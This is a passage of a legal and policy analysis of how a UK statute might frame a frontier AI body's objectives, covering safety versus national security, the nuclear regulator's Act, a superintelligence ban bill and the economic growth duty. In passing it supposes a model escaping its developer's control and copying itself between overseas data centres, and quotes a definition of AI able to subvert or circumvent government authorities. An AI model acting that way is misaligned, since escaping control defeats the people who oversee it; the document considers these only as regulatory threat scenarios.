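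The Court of Appeal had earlier called national security a "protean" concept, according to the summary in *The Secretary Of State For The Home Department v Shafiq Ur Rehman*. It was similarly deferential in 2013, when parliamentarians challenged the Home Secretary's refusal to let an Iranian dissident enter Britain to speak to them. The judges gave ministers a wide margin on national security and foreign policy, according to New Law Journal's *Immigration* (2013).

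Ministers' discretion over national security is limited. In Rehman, Lord Slynn said that ministers could not use national security to justify deporting someone for whatever reason they liked. Lord Hoffmann said that a tribunal could still find that the minister's opinion had no factual basis, or that no reasonable minister could have held it.

The ruling concerned a minister's own decision, so it is harder to apply to an independent body. Lord Hoffmann favoured deference mainly because ministers have special information and advice, and because the public can remove them. The board of a frontier AI body might have better information than the minister about a model, but nobody would have elected it. Suppose the body wanted to publish a finding and the minister objected that publication would damage national security. If the body's own objective were national security, it would be claiming to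 understand that objective better than the minister, whom the courts regard as the best judge of it. A body with a safety objective could treat the minister's view as one consideration among several. No court has decided such a case, but the prospect of losing one would influence the advice of the body's lawyers.

National security also covers more of foreign policy than the phrase suggests. Lord Hoffmann thought it "artificial" to separate the two. If a minister gave a frontier AI body guidance to help a trade negotiation, that purpose would seem to fall outside an Act about safety. Under a national security objective, the minister could argue that good relations with the United States protect Britain, and a judge would be reluctant to disagree.

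The effect on publication comes partly through freedom of information law. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has an absolute exemption for information that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them. This covers the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A second exemption covers other information that an authority needs to withhold to safeguard national security. The authority must weigh this second exemption against the public interest in disclosure, but a minister can certify that the exemption is needed, and the certificate is conclusive unless someone successfully appeals against it.

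Both exemptions depend on the information, not the body's objective, so a safety body could use them too. It could also withhold information that would endanger someone's health or safety, if the public interest favoured secrecy. The objective would matter indirectly, because a body with a national security objective would tend to work more closely with the intelligence agencies, and more of its files would relate to them.

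### Five examples

The table assumes that an Act names one of the two objectives and defines neither.

| Example | Safety | National security |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people to make a biological weapon | Clearly covered | Clearly covered |
| Criminals use a model for fraud | Arguable, because the harm is mainly financial | Arguable for fraud that threatens the banking system, but not for ordinary fraud |
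| A model escapes its developer's control abroad | Clearly covered if it could harm people in Britain | Arguable, and a court would probably accept a minister's view that it was covered |
| A model makes discriminatory decisions | Arguable if a decision endangers someone's health, but otherwise not covered | Not covered |
| A chatbot encourages children to harm themselves | Clearly covered | Not covered |

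Fraud is an awkward case because it is one of Kyle's own examples. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists impersonation scams among the crimes for which people already use AI. Yet Kyle's written statement mentioned protecting citizens from crime "alongside" national security, as if they were two aims. Parliament drew the same distinction in the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lists national security and the prevention of serious crime as separate grounds for the work of the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ. If an Act gave AISI national security as its sole objective, the legal basis for its criminal misuse team might be weak, and the basis for its work on child sexual abuse images would be weaker still. Drafters could avoid this by adding serious crime to the objective, or by writing "security" without "national", though a court would then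 have to decide what "security" meant.

The escaped model is a difficult case because traditional threats to national security, such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage, come from people with hostile intentions, and the model may have no such person behind it. However, Lord Hoffmann's definition does not require an enemy, and the indirect threats that Lord Slynn accepted could include a model copying itself between data centres overseas. The minister would still have to point to a real possibility of harm to Britain. A safety objective avoids the question of intention but leaves open whose safety counts. If the model had harmed people only in Brazil, a British body might need wording that covered people outside the UK.

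Whether a safety objective covers discrimination would depend on how much weight a court gave to the way people in AI policy use the word "safety". Ministers in 2023 used it to include bias. In ordinary English, though, someone who loses a job because of a biased screening tool has been treated unjustly, but few people would call the tool unsafe. If Parliament wanted the body to test for discrimination, it would do better to say so in the statute.

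### The case for each

One argument for a national security objective is that it may help the body persuade the intelligence services and foreign governments to share classified information. Testers need some of this information to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and so whether a model's answer would help someone make one. The argument is plausible, but AISI was already planning tests that drew on very sensitive knowledge when it was called the Safety Institute. Its new name also did not guarantee an ally's cooperation, as the White House's request to American laboratories in September 2026 showed.

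A stronger argument is that a national security objective would give the body grounds to refuse work. AISI has limited staff, and almost any harm that involves AI could be called a safety problem. Other regulators already deal with discrimination, data protection and online content. A chief executive with this objective could turn down a request to study biased recruitment software and keep her staff on biological weapons. The objective would be less help against a minister, who could describe a favoured project as national security work and expect the courts to defer.

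The main attraction of a safety objective is that it covers harm to people whatever its cause. A developer's carelessness can hurt as many people as a terrorist's plan. Under a safety objective, testers can study a harm without first showing that it threatens the country as a whole.

A safety objective is also easier to reconcile with public reporting than a national security one, because people can protect themselves from a danger only if they know about it. The Food Standards Agency, for example, has a statutory power to publish its advice and the information it collects. But some findings about frontier AI would have to stay secret under either objective. AISI left the details of its dual-use science work out of its research agenda, and a safety body would presumably not publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards.

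The weakness of safety as an objective is its breadth. Some people want the remit to be broader still, including Parliament's human rights committee, which has its own list of AI harms. Parliament could limit the objective to serious harm. AISI already does something similar when it chooses subjects, giving priority to risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security, those that the most advanced models make worse, and those that a government-backed body is best placed to reduce.

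### Separate purposes in the nuclear regulator's Act

Parliament could also include both aims and define each. The Commons committee that wants a regulator separate from AISI has called for an "AI Safety and Security Bill". According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee listed ten weaknesses in current safeguards, the first being that unacceptable harms and risk thresholds are not defined.

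The Energy Act 2013 contains a model for such definitions. It gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) five "purposes", which work as objectives: nuclear safety, health and safety on nuclear sites, nuclear security, nuclear safeguards (mainly checks that civil material does not end up in weapons) and the transport of radioactive material. Under section 78, the ONR must do "whatever it considers appropriate" for these purposes.

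The Act defines safety and security differently. The safety purposes are to protect people from "risks of harm from ionising radiations" from nuclear sites, whether an accident or an attack releases the radiation. The security purposes include securing nuclear premises and materials, equipment and software for enriching uranium, and sensitive information.

"Security" therefore means something different here than it does in AISI's name. The ONR makes sure that nuclear material is secure, whereas AISI tries to make the country secure against AI models. An Act for a frontier AI body might need both meanings. Its safety purpose could be to protect people from serious harm by frontier models, and its security purpose could include keeping model weights and the government's own test methods from people who should not have them.

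Separate purposes also allow Parliament to confine some ministerial controls to security. After consulting the ONR, a minister can serve it with a notice specifying types of information about civil nuclear premises that need protection in the interests of national security. Under section 94 of the Energy Act, the ONR needs the minister's consent to issue security guidance, or a statement of its security policy, if the ONR considers that the document concerns government policy on national security. Codes of practice, annual plans and advice in a particular case are exempt. Ministers also have wider powers to give directions on national security grounds. Safety guidance does not generally require consent, although the minister can direct the ONR to submit other types of communication.

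Safety and security cannot always be separated. The government's explanatory notes to the Energy Act give the example of a rule about who may enter part of a nuclear site, which could serve either purpose. Such overlaps would be much more common in AI. For example, a finding that a model can break into hospital computer systems concerns both patient safety and national security. If a frontier AI body needed ministers' consent for every publication that touched on national security policy, ministers could hold back many of its most important findings. A narrower rule could require consent only for technical details that would help an attacker, leaving the body free to publish its conclusion that the model is dangerous.

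Two other features of the Act would need changing. The ONR's nuclear safety purposes cover radiation only from sites in England, Wales and Scotland. A frontier AI body with an equivalent limit could do little about the leading models, since most of their developers are American. Parliament did not rank the ONR's five purposes, so the ONR must use its own judgement if its safety and security purposes conflict.

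A statutory list of purposes is also slow to change. Parliament passed another Act in 2018 to rewrite the safeguards purposes as Britain prepared to leave Euratom, the European nuclear organisation. Ministers can update some technical terms, such as "radioactive material", by regulations, but they cannot add a purpose that way. If an AI body had a fixed list, a new type of harm might fall outside it, but a minister could not remove a purpose just by announcing the change.

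### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The main bill on advanced AI before Parliament in autumn 2026 used security to define what it would ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September as a private member's bill. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in the UK, and ControlAI's published draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

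Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition of a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It does not include Parliament, the courts or the company that built the system. A model that escaped its developer would therefore meet the definition only if it could also defeat or evade at least one of the listed authorities and seriously damage the country's security as a result.

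The ban in the draft depends on "the security of the United Kingdom", which the draft does not define. The draft would also restrict "precursor skills", abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence, and these cover safety as well as security. One is the ability to develop technologies that pose a substantial risk to "public safety or national security", such as biological weapons. Another is the ability to manipulate people into doing things that cause serious harm, including psychological harm, to themselves or others.

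The draft gives the main powers to the Home Secretary, in keeping with its title. Inspectors could test any AI system during an inspection and forbid the developer to watch the tests or keep the detailed results. The Home Secretary could disclose only general conclusions from those tests. Parliament would receive a summary of the government's emergency plans, and the full version would go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies. The draft does not create a new enforcement body. The Home Secretary could appoint an existing public authority to carry out enforcement but would remain responsible for it. If she chose AISI, it would become a regulator in this field.

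Sobel also made the political case on security grounds, telling MPs that Britain could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed such a threat to its national security to develop. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was listed for 13 November, with little chance of further progress without the government's support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Ministers were, however, exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

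## The growth duty and whether it would reach an AI body

Ministers can apply the growth duty in the Deregulation Act 2015 to a regulator years after Parliament created it, without amending the regulator's own Act. A frontier AI body could therefore come under the duty even if its founding Act did not mention growth. But the duty applies only to "regulatory functions", and it is debatable whether testing a model is one.

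### Sections 108 to 111

The Act's explanatory notes trace the duty to a review of an earlier code of practice for regulators. The review found that regulators tended to treat growth as secondary to their statutory duties. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (2015) added in an impact assessment that some regulators took too little account of the economic consequences of their actions and placed unnecessary burdens on business.

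Section 108 requires anyone exercising a regulatory function that it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must consider, in particular, how important it is for growth that they act only when needed and proportionately.

That second part requires a regulator to consider the *importance* of acting only when needed, which is weaker than a duty to act only when needed. If an AI regulator with uncertain evidence of harm wanted to pause a model's training, under section 108 it would have to consider whether it needed to act at all, and whether a lighter measure, such as closer monitoring, would be enough. It would not have to prove that harm was coming, but if it had no record of considering these questions, the developer could challenge the pause in court on that ground.

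The duty applies only to functions that a minister specifies by order under section 109. The minister must first consult whoever exercises those functions and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order in draft. The order cannot cover functions so far as they concern devolved matters in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

Ministers made the main order in 2017, and the duty took effect on 29 March that year. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* page on GOV.UK, the order covers most national regulators but not local councils or fire authorities. Because the order specifies functions, the duty can apply to only part of an organisation's work.

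Section 110 lets ministers issue guidance on the duty, and regulators must also have regard to that guidance. Ministers must consult on a draft and get the approval of both Houses before issuing it.

The original 2015 Act did not require regulators to report on what they had done. Section 16 of the *Enterprise Act 2016* would change that by adding a section 110A, under which each regulator would have to publish regular reports on how the growth duty had affected its work and assess what businesses thought of that effect. But ministers have never brought section 16 into force. The business department instead wrote a voluntary framework of measures, and says the government "expects" regulators to report against it.

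### Growth against protection in the 2024 guidance

Conservative ministers issued the current guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), on 21 May 2024, the day before Rishi Sunak called a general election. It is fairly protective of regulators' other work. Regulators may not use the growth duty to excuse a breach of their other duties, and ministers did not intend the pursuit of growth to weaken protections that people need. Ministers accepted that a regulator might consider growth and conclude that another duty took precedence. They described regulators as independent and "best placed" to balance growth against their other duties.

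The guidance also plays down the conflict between growth and protection, on the grounds that a healthy population is more productive and that people buy new products more readily when they trust them to be safe. This is often true, but it does not help a regulator when the two do conflict.

Ministers defined growth as growth of the whole UK economy in the medium to long term. They listed seven "drivers" of it, including innovation, skills, trade and environmental sustainability, without ranking them. Under this definition, the loss of one investment is not the same as lower growth across the economy over several years. That would matter to an AI body if a developer argued that a warning about its model would lose Britain a data centre. The body could also cite the growth duty as a reason to publish the warning, because a cyberattack that shut down hospitals or banks would reduce growth.

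The duty can also widen a regulator's choices. According to the guidance, a regulator may use it to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that "would otherwise have been discounted" under its other duties. A body whose Act mentioned only safety could not normally count trade in an option's favour, but it could do so if the growth duty covered the decision and it still met its safety objective.

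One passage in the guidance fits frontier AI badly. It lists regulating the application of a technology "rather than the technology itself" as a sign that a regulator supports innovation. A frontier AI regulator would probably do the opposite, because it would set rules for general-purpose models before anyone knew all their uses. It could lawfully depart from the guidance if it properly concluded that the passage was irrelevant or that other considerations outweighed it, and it should record its reasons. The same list also includes regulating a new area of technology, which the regulator could cite in its support.

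The guidance overstates the duty in places. It summarises section 108 as requiring regulators to "ensure" that their action is necessary and proportionate, and it twice refers to "due regard" where the Act has only "regard". A court would apply the Act, but a regulator's staff are more likely to consult the guidance than the Act.

### The extension to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat

Ministers extended the duty to the communications, energy and water regulators on the day they issued the guidance. They reasoned that regulators in general shape investment through their decisions about licences and permitted technologies and through how they deal with companies. That reasoning applies with some force to these three, whose industries spend heavily on networks.

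The extension also brought in regulators with duties to protect people from serious harm. The guidance gives online safety, which is among Ofcom's duties, as an example of a duty that a regulator may have to balance against growth. That example could support concerns that Ofcom would now go easier on social media companies. But the guidance also says that growth does not excuse a failure to perform another duty, and Ofcom's duties to secure adequate protection from harmful content are stronger in law than a duty to have regard to growth.

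The Communications Act 2003 already required Ofcom to consider investment and innovation where they seemed relevant. The new duty also requires it to consider growth across the whole economy whenever it exercises a function that the order covers.

The growth duty does not cover the competition powers that the three regulators share with the Competition and Markets Authority, or Ofcom's role in media mergers. Ministers also regarded the schemes that Ofgem runs on the government's behalf as administrative, not regulatory, and so outside the duty.

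The extension shows how a body can acquire the duty long after its creation. Parliament set up Ofcom two decades earlier with a carefully arranged list of duties, and ministers added growth by amending an order. Both Houses had to approve the change, but Parliament does not normally alter the text of such an order, so members could not have accepted the duty for broadband and rejected it for online safety.

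### What the duty has changed

The fullest evidence is in *Regulating for growth* (January 2026), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog. The NAO surveyed regulators from a list that the business department supplied, and interviewed some of them and their sponsor departments. Of the 56 regulators that responded to the survey, 71% reported taking specific action because of the duty, such as adding growth to their impact assessments or giving it more prominence in their decisions.

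Ofgem gave the largest example, telling the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up an additional £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. In a much smaller example, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had launched an online tool that 6,000 small businesses used to write privacy notices.

These are regulators' own accounts, and the auditors did not check them. A regulator has a reason to tell a government watchdog that it takes a statutory duty seriously. The duty's effect is also hard to isolate. Britain needed new power lines to connect industry and low-carbon generators, so Ofgem might have accelerated the spending without the duty.

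The auditors could not conclude whether the duty had made a material difference to growth, because the government did not have the data. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators under the duty, and only 18 regulators responded when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024. The decision not to bring the statutory reporting requirement into force probably explains part of this lack of data. Parliament had also paid little attention to the duty, which only four select committee hearings had mentioned since its introduction.

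Two parliamentary committees then examined what the government wanted regulators to do for growth. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *Time is money* on 12 May 2026. According to its press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*, the committee found that unclear guidance, legislative restrictions and the need to balance growth with other duties might prevent regulators from supporting growth. It asked ministers to give clear guidance on these trade-offs and to provide "political cover" when they wanted a regulator to take more risk. Its chair, Baroness Hayter, said the government itself had to decide how much risk the public should face.

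The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in June on the government's wider plan to make regulation support growth. Its main criticism, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026), was that the Treasury and the business department had no "robust plan" to cut the cost of regulation. The committee's press release, in WiredGov's *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity*, adds that the Treasury had not defined growth in any detail beyond an increase in GDP, had no target or timescale for it, and did not know which risks it expected regulators to take.

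This seems to conflict with the auditors' survey, in which nearly 70% of regulators agreed that the 2024 guidance defined growth clearly. The likely explanation is that the regulators and the MPs were considering different questions. A regulator can know from the guidance that growth means the long-term growth of the UK economy without knowing how much extra risk ministers would accept to get it. The National Audit Office gave the example of mortgages, where relaxing the affordability rules lets more people buy homes but also means more buyers will lose them. The guidance does not indicate how far a regulator should go, and the auditors found that the government had not asked departments to state how much risk they would tolerate.

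That omission would be more serious for frontier AI, because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure as well as a lender can estimate defaults. If the growth duty applied, an AI body would have to decide for itself how much danger was worth accepting, and ministers could later criticise whatever it decided.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government had committed to strengthening the growth duty before the National Audit Office reported in January 2026. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill, and a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament listed it as a full bill for the session, not a draft one.

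City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* quotes government briefing notes on a plan to give leading regulators a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their important core function". The notes gave Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive as examples. Ministers would also gain a statutory power to issue strategic steers, which they could use to "define what growth means in different regulatory contexts".

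The government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), published in July, described the change a little differently. Regulators would have to "actively support" growth alongside their core responsibilities. Sector-specific steers would replace the single set of guidance, and there would be new reporting requirements.

A duty to "prioritise" growth could be quite different from a duty to "actively support" it. If Parliament told a regulator to prioritise growth, without qualification, growth might come before some of the regulator's other aims. A duty to actively support growth without undermining the regulator's core function would be closer to the financial regulators' secondary objective. Either duty would require more than section 108 does now.

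The power to define growth could matter as much as the stronger duty. If a minister defined growth for an AI regulator as faster adoption of AI by British companies, almost any delay to a new model would count against the regulator. Another minister might emphasise long-term public confidence in AI, which would favour caution. At present, ministers need the approval of both Houses to issue guidance on the duty. It is not yet clear whether each steer would also need that approval, or whether a regulator would have to follow a steer or merely have regard to it.

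A second part of the bill covers "sandboxes", in which businesses test new products under temporarily relaxed rules. One would be an AI Growth Lab for AI products that existing regulation holds back. This would be separate from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, though a company could well want to use a frontier model in its trial.

The bill's future became less certain when the government changed in July. On 7 September the new Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed that the bill would provide the sandbox powers and promised that they would be ready to use in 2027. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), promotes these powers at some length but does not mention a stronger growth duty or the new steers, though that may only reflect the subject of his speech. However, the new government does seem willing to drop parts of the programme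 it inherited. In November the law firm Travers Smith reported, in *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), that ministers appeared to have shelved a competition law bill from the same King's Speech.

By early December 2026, there was no clear sign that ministers had introduced the Regulating for Growth Bill in Parliament. Until they publish its clauses, a drafter has to work with the law in section 108.

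### Is testing a model a regulatory function?

Section 111 of the Act defines a regulatory function as either rule-making or compliance work. Rule-making means using powers given by legislation to impose requirements, restrictions or conditions on an activity, set standards for it or give guidance about it. Compliance work is any function that "relates to the securing of compliance with" such rules, or to enforcing them. An "activity" includes providing goods and services, so supplying a frontier model would count, and training one very probably would too.

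The duty does not cover AISI today. AISI did not exist when ministers made the 2017 order, and the 2024 extension added only Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat. Ministers could not simply add it, because AISI has no statutory powers to make rules and there are no statutory rules for frontier models that it could check compliance with. Being part of the Cabinet Office would not exempt it, since the definition expressly includes functions that officials exercise on behalf of the Crown.

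Compliance work may be an exception. Rule-making counts as a regulatory function only if the function itself comes from legislation, but compliance work counts if the *rules* do. The 2024 guidance omits this distinction and summarises both as functions under an Act. If Ofcom asked AISI to test whether a chatbot met a legal requirement on online safety, that test might be a regulatory function even though no statute mentions AISI. Ministers would still need to make an order to apply the growth duty to it.

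If Parliament created an evaluator whose only function was to test models that developers volunteer and report what it finds, that function would probably not be regulatory on the wording of section 111, though no court appears to have decided the point. The evaluator would impose nothing, set no standard and check nobody's compliance with a rule. Section 111 defines a regulatory function by what it is in law, so the evaluator's function would not become regulatory just because a damning report might cost a developer more than a fine would.

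A developer could argue that the evaluator gives guidance whenever it explains how to fix a weakness. Advice to one company about one model is probably not "guidance" in this sense, because the word appears beside standards and conditions, which usually apply to everyone who carries on an activity. The argument would be stronger if the evaluator published its recommendations for all developers to follow.

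Most proposals would have the body do more than voluntary testing. The table applies the definition to functions that a founding Act might give it.

| Function in the founding Act | Is it regulatory? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models that developers volunteer and report the results | Probably not | It involves no rule, standard or guidance |
| Fund research on AI safety | Probably not | It resembles the schemes that Ofgem administers for the government |
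| Publish guidance for developers on testing their own models | Yes | Giving guidance is part of the definition |
| Set a technical standard for model safeguards | Yes | Setting standards is part of the definition |
| Order a developer to provide a model for testing | Probably | The order imposes a requirement on the developer |
| Test whether a model breaches a legal safety limit | Probably | The test relates to securing compliance |
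| Pause training or prohibit a release | Yes | Both are restrictions on an activity |
| Prosecute a developer | No | The Act excludes bringing criminal proceedings |

An evaluator with no power to fine or restrict anyone would still exercise a regulatory function if its Act told it to publish guidance. AISI already has a leading role in drafting international technical standards. If an Act made this one of its statutory functions, ministers could argue that it was "setting standards", although a body that only contributes a draft to an international committee does not set the final standard.

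The power to demand access to a model is the entry most open to dispute. The word "requirements" in section 111 is broad, and an order to hand over a model is a requirement in ordinary English. A lawyer for the body could argue that the word means rules about how to carry on a business, and that a demand for access is only a step before testing. If a court preferred the broad reading, the decision to demand access would be regulatory, while the testing that followed might not be. The growth duty could then apply when the body chose which developers to approach and how much work to impose on them, but not when it decided what the results meant.

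Separating the evaluator from the regulator would not necessarily exempt the evaluator from the duty either. The Commons committee that reported in November 2026 wanted AISI to provide technical evidence to a regulator with power to stop a model's release. If the regulator used AISI's tests to check whether developers were obeying the law, those tests would relate to securing compliance. If the same staff ran an identical test for their own research the following week, the duty would not cover it. Considering growth in only one case would be awkward, so the body might consider it in both, but that would be lawful only if its founding Act allowed growth to influence its research.

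The growth duty would have a limited effect on a finding about a dangerous model. In the earlier example, the evaluator made a cyberattack finding ten days before the developer's investment announcement. If it had tested the model voluntarily and for its own purposes, section 108 would probably not apply to its decision about when to publish. If it had been checking compliance with a legal limit, and ministers had made an order covering that work, it would have to consider growth before deciding. But it would consider the growth of the whole economy, including the damage that attacks could do to it, and its safety objective would still bind it.

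### Including or excluding the body

If the founding Act did not mention the growth duty, the duty would apply to the body only if a minister made an order. The minister would have to consult the body but would not need its consent. Any minister could make the order, so the business secretary could apply the duty to a body that answered to the Cabinet Office.

Parliament could exclude the body more securely by providing that no order under section 109 may specify its functions. Ministers would then need another Act to apply the duty. The exclusion would also have to allow for the Regulating for Growth Bill. The briefing notes refer to a list of leading regulators, which suggests that the new duty may attach to whole organisations instead of individual functions. If it did, a ban on section 109 orders might not stop ministers from adding the AI body to the new list. The later of the two Acts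 would need to take account of the earlier one.

The founding Act could apply the growth duty in section 108 to the body's regulatory functions from the outset, without an order. The duty would still not cover voluntary testing or research grants, and ministers could not add them by order because section 109 lets them specify only regulatory functions. To cover everything the body did, Parliament would need to include a separate growth duty in the founding Act.

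A middle course would apply section 108 to only some of the body's regulatory functions. Parliament might want the body to consider growth when it writes guidance that costs developers money to follow, but not when it tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Ministers could make this distinction by order, but a later minister could change it with Parliament's approval. Putting it in the Act would make it harder to change, and the body's lawyers would not have to work out from section 111 whether each new test was regulatory.

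Devolution would slightly complicate any of these versions. National security is reserved to the UK Parliament, so a section 109 order could cover work on it throughout the UK. A function concerned with AI in Scottish hospitals or schools might be partly devolved, and the order could not apply the growth duty to the devolved part.

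## Whether growth or innovation should be an objective

The growth duty requires a regulator to consider growth, whereas an objective would require it to act to advance growth. In March 2025 Luke Murphy, a Labour backbencher, proposed a bill to give "certain statutory regulators" a growth objective, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective)* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, who has since become the AI minister, was one of the eleven other MPs behind the bill. Murphy introduced it under the ten-minute rule, which gives an MP ten minutes to make a case but no priority in the parliamentary timetable. Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill 2024-26* (2025) shows no progress after the first reading.

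Murphy said growth would become "a statutory objective, not an afterthought", but he also described a weaker requirement, that every regulator would have to "consider" how its decisions affected investment, innovation and prosperity. Regulators under the growth duty already have to do something close to this. Murphy promised that regulators would stay independent and that the government would continue to protect safety, but did not say what a regulator should do when safety and growth conflict.

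### The argument for a growth aim

Supporters of a growth objective start by arguing that it would offset officials' incentive to delay approving products. If an official approves a product that kills someone, the victim can be identified, and the official may have to explain the decision to a parliamentary committee. Nobody can identify a person who would have lived if a product had been approved sooner, so officials who want to avoid blame will lean towards delay.

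This is plausible, but recent British writing on regulation supports it only indirectly. *The Rise of the Regulators* (Vitali and Marsh, 2024), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, describes a "risk aversion ratchet", which it attributes to a political culture preoccupied with safety, the ease of making new rules and the lack of any incentive to remove old ones. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), by a former senior Treasury official and a former business minister, argues that governments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and never appear in the responsible department's budget. Ministers are therefore tempted to treat regulation as a "free good". Britain has over 30% more regulators than in 2000, and the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by about 80% between 2000 and 2020.

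The budget argument fits a frontier AI regulator well. If the regulator held back a model for three months, the developer would lose sales and its customers would lose the use of the model, but the regulator's own accounts would not change. The length of the statute book is weaker evidence, because a word count cannot show which rules do more harm than good, and hardly any of those words concern frontier AI. Kingman and Vadera's remedies also weigh against a growth objective. They would simplify regulators' duties and make a separate statutory body, a UK Innovation Office, responsible for getting disruptive products to market.

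Supporters also repeat the argument in the 2024 guidance on the growth duty that people adopt products more readily when they trust them. Kingman and Vadera's example of good regulation is Open Banking, which made the largest banks let customers share their account data securely with authorised companies and had about 17 million users by April 2026. From the other side of politics, *Fair Rules, Fair Growth* (Roche, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 79% of the public thought rules important for a stable economy and a secure society. Neither example tests whether safeguards increase the use of frontier AI. If they do, a body that pursues safety well will promote growth without being told to. A growth objective would then make a difference only when growth and safety require different decisions, which is when the objective is most dangerous.

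A more practical argument for a growth or innovation objective is that it would help the body keep the support of developers and ministers. AISI depends on developers for access to models and on ministers for its budget, and either could lose patience with testers who ignored the cost of their requests. Murphy's speech gives an example of a regulator that lost such support. Companies that ran payment systems complained about dealing with three regulators, and the government announced that it would abolish one of them, the Payment Systems Regulator, and move its work into the Financial Conduct Authority. Parliament had given the Payment Systems Regulator objectives to promote competition and innovation in 2013, but the government still decided to abolish it. Ministers and companies probably judge a regulator more by how it treats them than by its statutory objectives.

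Murphy's best argument concerns democracy. He said that regulators had been "forced to make politically sensitive decisions in a vacuum". How much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper services or new medicines is a political question, and there is a good case for Parliament to answer it. But a bare growth objective would establish only that growth matters, and the body would still have to decide how much safety to give up for it.

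### The argument against

Opponents argue that a body with a duty to promote a product has a reason to understate the product's dangers. Suppose a test gives an ambiguous result and the testers must decide whether to spend another month on it. If their organisation also has to show progress on investment, someone will point out that the extra month could slow that progress. A series of such decisions could bias the body's work even if no one acts corruptly or suppresses a finding.

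They add that other parts of government already promote growth. The Chancellor used the November 2026 Budget to restore the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit that will challenge regulators to encourage growth and investment. ABC Money's *William Sargent becomes chair of Better Regulation Executive* (2026) reports that the unit is meant to help cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the Parliament. It can press a regulator to change its practices without an amendment to the regulator's Act.

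A supporter of a growth objective could reply that pressure from central government has a poor record. According to the National Audit Office's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*, the plan that set the 25% target was the tenth initiative in 20 years to reduce the cost of regulation. Still, not all of them failed by their own measures. An earlier Better Regulation Executive reported savings of more than £3.5 billion a year from one that ran between 2005 and 2010.

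The strongest objection to giving an evaluator a growth objective is that it could make the evaluator's reassuring findings less credible. An evaluator cannot make anyone act, so its findings matter only if people believe them. If a body with a duty to promote AI reported that a model was safe enough for hospitals to use, readers would have reason to discount the report. They might take the same body's warning that a model was dangerous more seriously, because it went against the body's own aim. But reassuring findings are the ones that encourage adoption, so a growth objective could weaken the evaluator's main contribution to growth.

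A body with safety as its only aim would also be biased, since its budget and importance may rise with the danger it reports. Developers already have a motive to accuse it of this. The body could answer suspicions that it overstates or understates danger by publishing its methods and letting outsiders repeat its tests, but it could not do this for tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

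### Agencies that governments split

The standard example of a conflicted safety body is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes years of mounting allegations in the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's safety rules were not rigorous enough to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

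The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, about four years after the new regulator opened. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived the split and still influenced the regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the commission it replaced, and a new statute could not change how they thought about their work.

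Japan left its nuclear regulator inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, until the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Within months the government announced that oversight would move to a new agency under the environment ministry. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office similarly took it out of a department whose job included promoting the British AI industry.

Before the Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after the interests of British farmers and food companies and shared responsibility for food safety with other departments. When BSE spread through British cattle in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the ministry told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to people.

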